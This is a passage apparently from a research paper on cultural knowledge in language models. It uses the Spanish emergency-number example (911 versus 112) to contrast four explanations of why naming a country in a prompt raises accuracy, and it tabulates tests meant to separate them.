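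### The emergency number in Spanish

An example from Mor-Lan and colleagues shows how the four views differ. They asked a model in Spanish for the national emergency number, and it replied "911", which is right for Mexico but not for Spain, where the number is 112. Suppose the user lives in Spain and the model answers "112" once the prompt names Spain.

Naming the country in a Spanish question about the emergency number raises accuracy by 100 points for a user in Spain and by zero for a user in Mexico, because the model already gives Mexico's number when no country is named. The model and its stored facts are the same in both cases. The gain is therefore weak evidence for the hidden-knowledge view, which holds that the model had stored Spain's number, 112, and the plain question failed to bring it out. Better evidence of a recall failure would be a model that gives the wrong number even when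 the question names Spain, while its activations rank 112 first.

On the ambiguity view, "911" is a reasonable reply. The model has chosen a country, and its choice doesn't show whether it knows the number for the others. Asking which country the user meant or listing several numbers would have been more helpful. If the model still answered "911" after the prompt named Spain, that would be evidence against this view.

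How easily a model can guess depends on how the researcher asks the question. If the options are 911 and 112, a model can get the right answer for Spain by rejecting the American number, a rule that would fail for Mexico, which also uses 911. A correct answer given without options is stronger evidence of stored knowledge, but 112 works throughout the European Union, so a model needs only to know that Spain is in Europe. Chile would be a harder test because its police number is 133, which a model is unlikely to guess from the American or European number.

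The linking view explains little when the question is asked without context, since Spanish doesn't identify a single country. It becomes relevant if the user has already mentioned a flat in Seville and a rent in euros. A researcher could then ask the model where the user lives, what the emergency number in Spain is, and finally the user's own question. If the model answered the first two correctly but answered "911" to the last, that would show it had failed to connect the facts. A wrong answer about Spain's number would point to missing knowledge or failed recall.

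### Predictions that separate the views

The views predict different results in four tests. In the first, the prompt names the wrong country, such as France for a question whose answer key is Turkish. In the second, the model answers the framed question without answer options. In the third, the model answers a reworded version of the unframed question that still names no country. In the fourth, the model gives the answer for each of several countries.

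| Test | Hidden knowledge | Ambiguity | Guessing | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong country named | Answers shift to the French ones | Answers shift to the French ones | Answers change at random, or shift to whatever sounds French | Answers shift only in models that use a stated country |
| Free recall | The gain remains, but the model misses some facts that it can recognize | The gain remains | The gain shrinks, most of all for obscure facts | Direct questions about a country go well, and errors appear when the model has to infer it |
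| Paraphrases | Some wordings bring out the local answer | No wording helps unless it hints at the place | Rewording changes about as many answers as the frame does | Only wordings that direct attention to the user's background help |
| List by country | Some answers are missing or wrong, though the model gives them when asked about that country alone | The list is as accurate as separate framed questions | The list is less accurate than multiple-choice scores suggest | The list is accurate, but the model still gives the user the wrong country's answer |

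Naming the wrong country mainly helps rule out the possibility that adding a country name just changes answers at random. It can't show whether the gain comes from hidden knowledge or from making an ambiguous question clear, because answers should follow the named country in both cases.

Testing paraphrases could help show whether naming a culture draws out hidden knowledge or resolves an ambiguity in the question. Calderon and colleagues compared scores on two styles of wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. If the same were true of questions that don't name a culture, it would be evidence against the idea that models know the local answer and only need a better wording to give it. But their questions were complete, while a question that names no culture can lack information needed to answer it. Overall scores can also stay similar when changes on individual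 questions cancel out.

In free recall, a correct answer is stronger evidence about what a model knows than a failure is. In a study by Gekhman and colleagues, models sometimes failed to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts even though a ranking based on their activations put it first. If the gain from naming a culture is smaller without answer options, the difference could therefore reflect both the difficulty of producing an answer and the loss of easy guesses.

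A model that lists answers by country gives itself a country cue, because it writes "Spain" before the number in "Spain: 112". An accurate list is therefore consistent with both hidden knowledge and ambiguity, and only a difference between answers in the list and answers to separate questions would favour hidden knowledge. Models sometimes write such lists without being asked, as in the LocQA replies that gave both the local answer and the American one. In those cases the plain question did bring out the local fact, but the model lacked a reason to choose one country.
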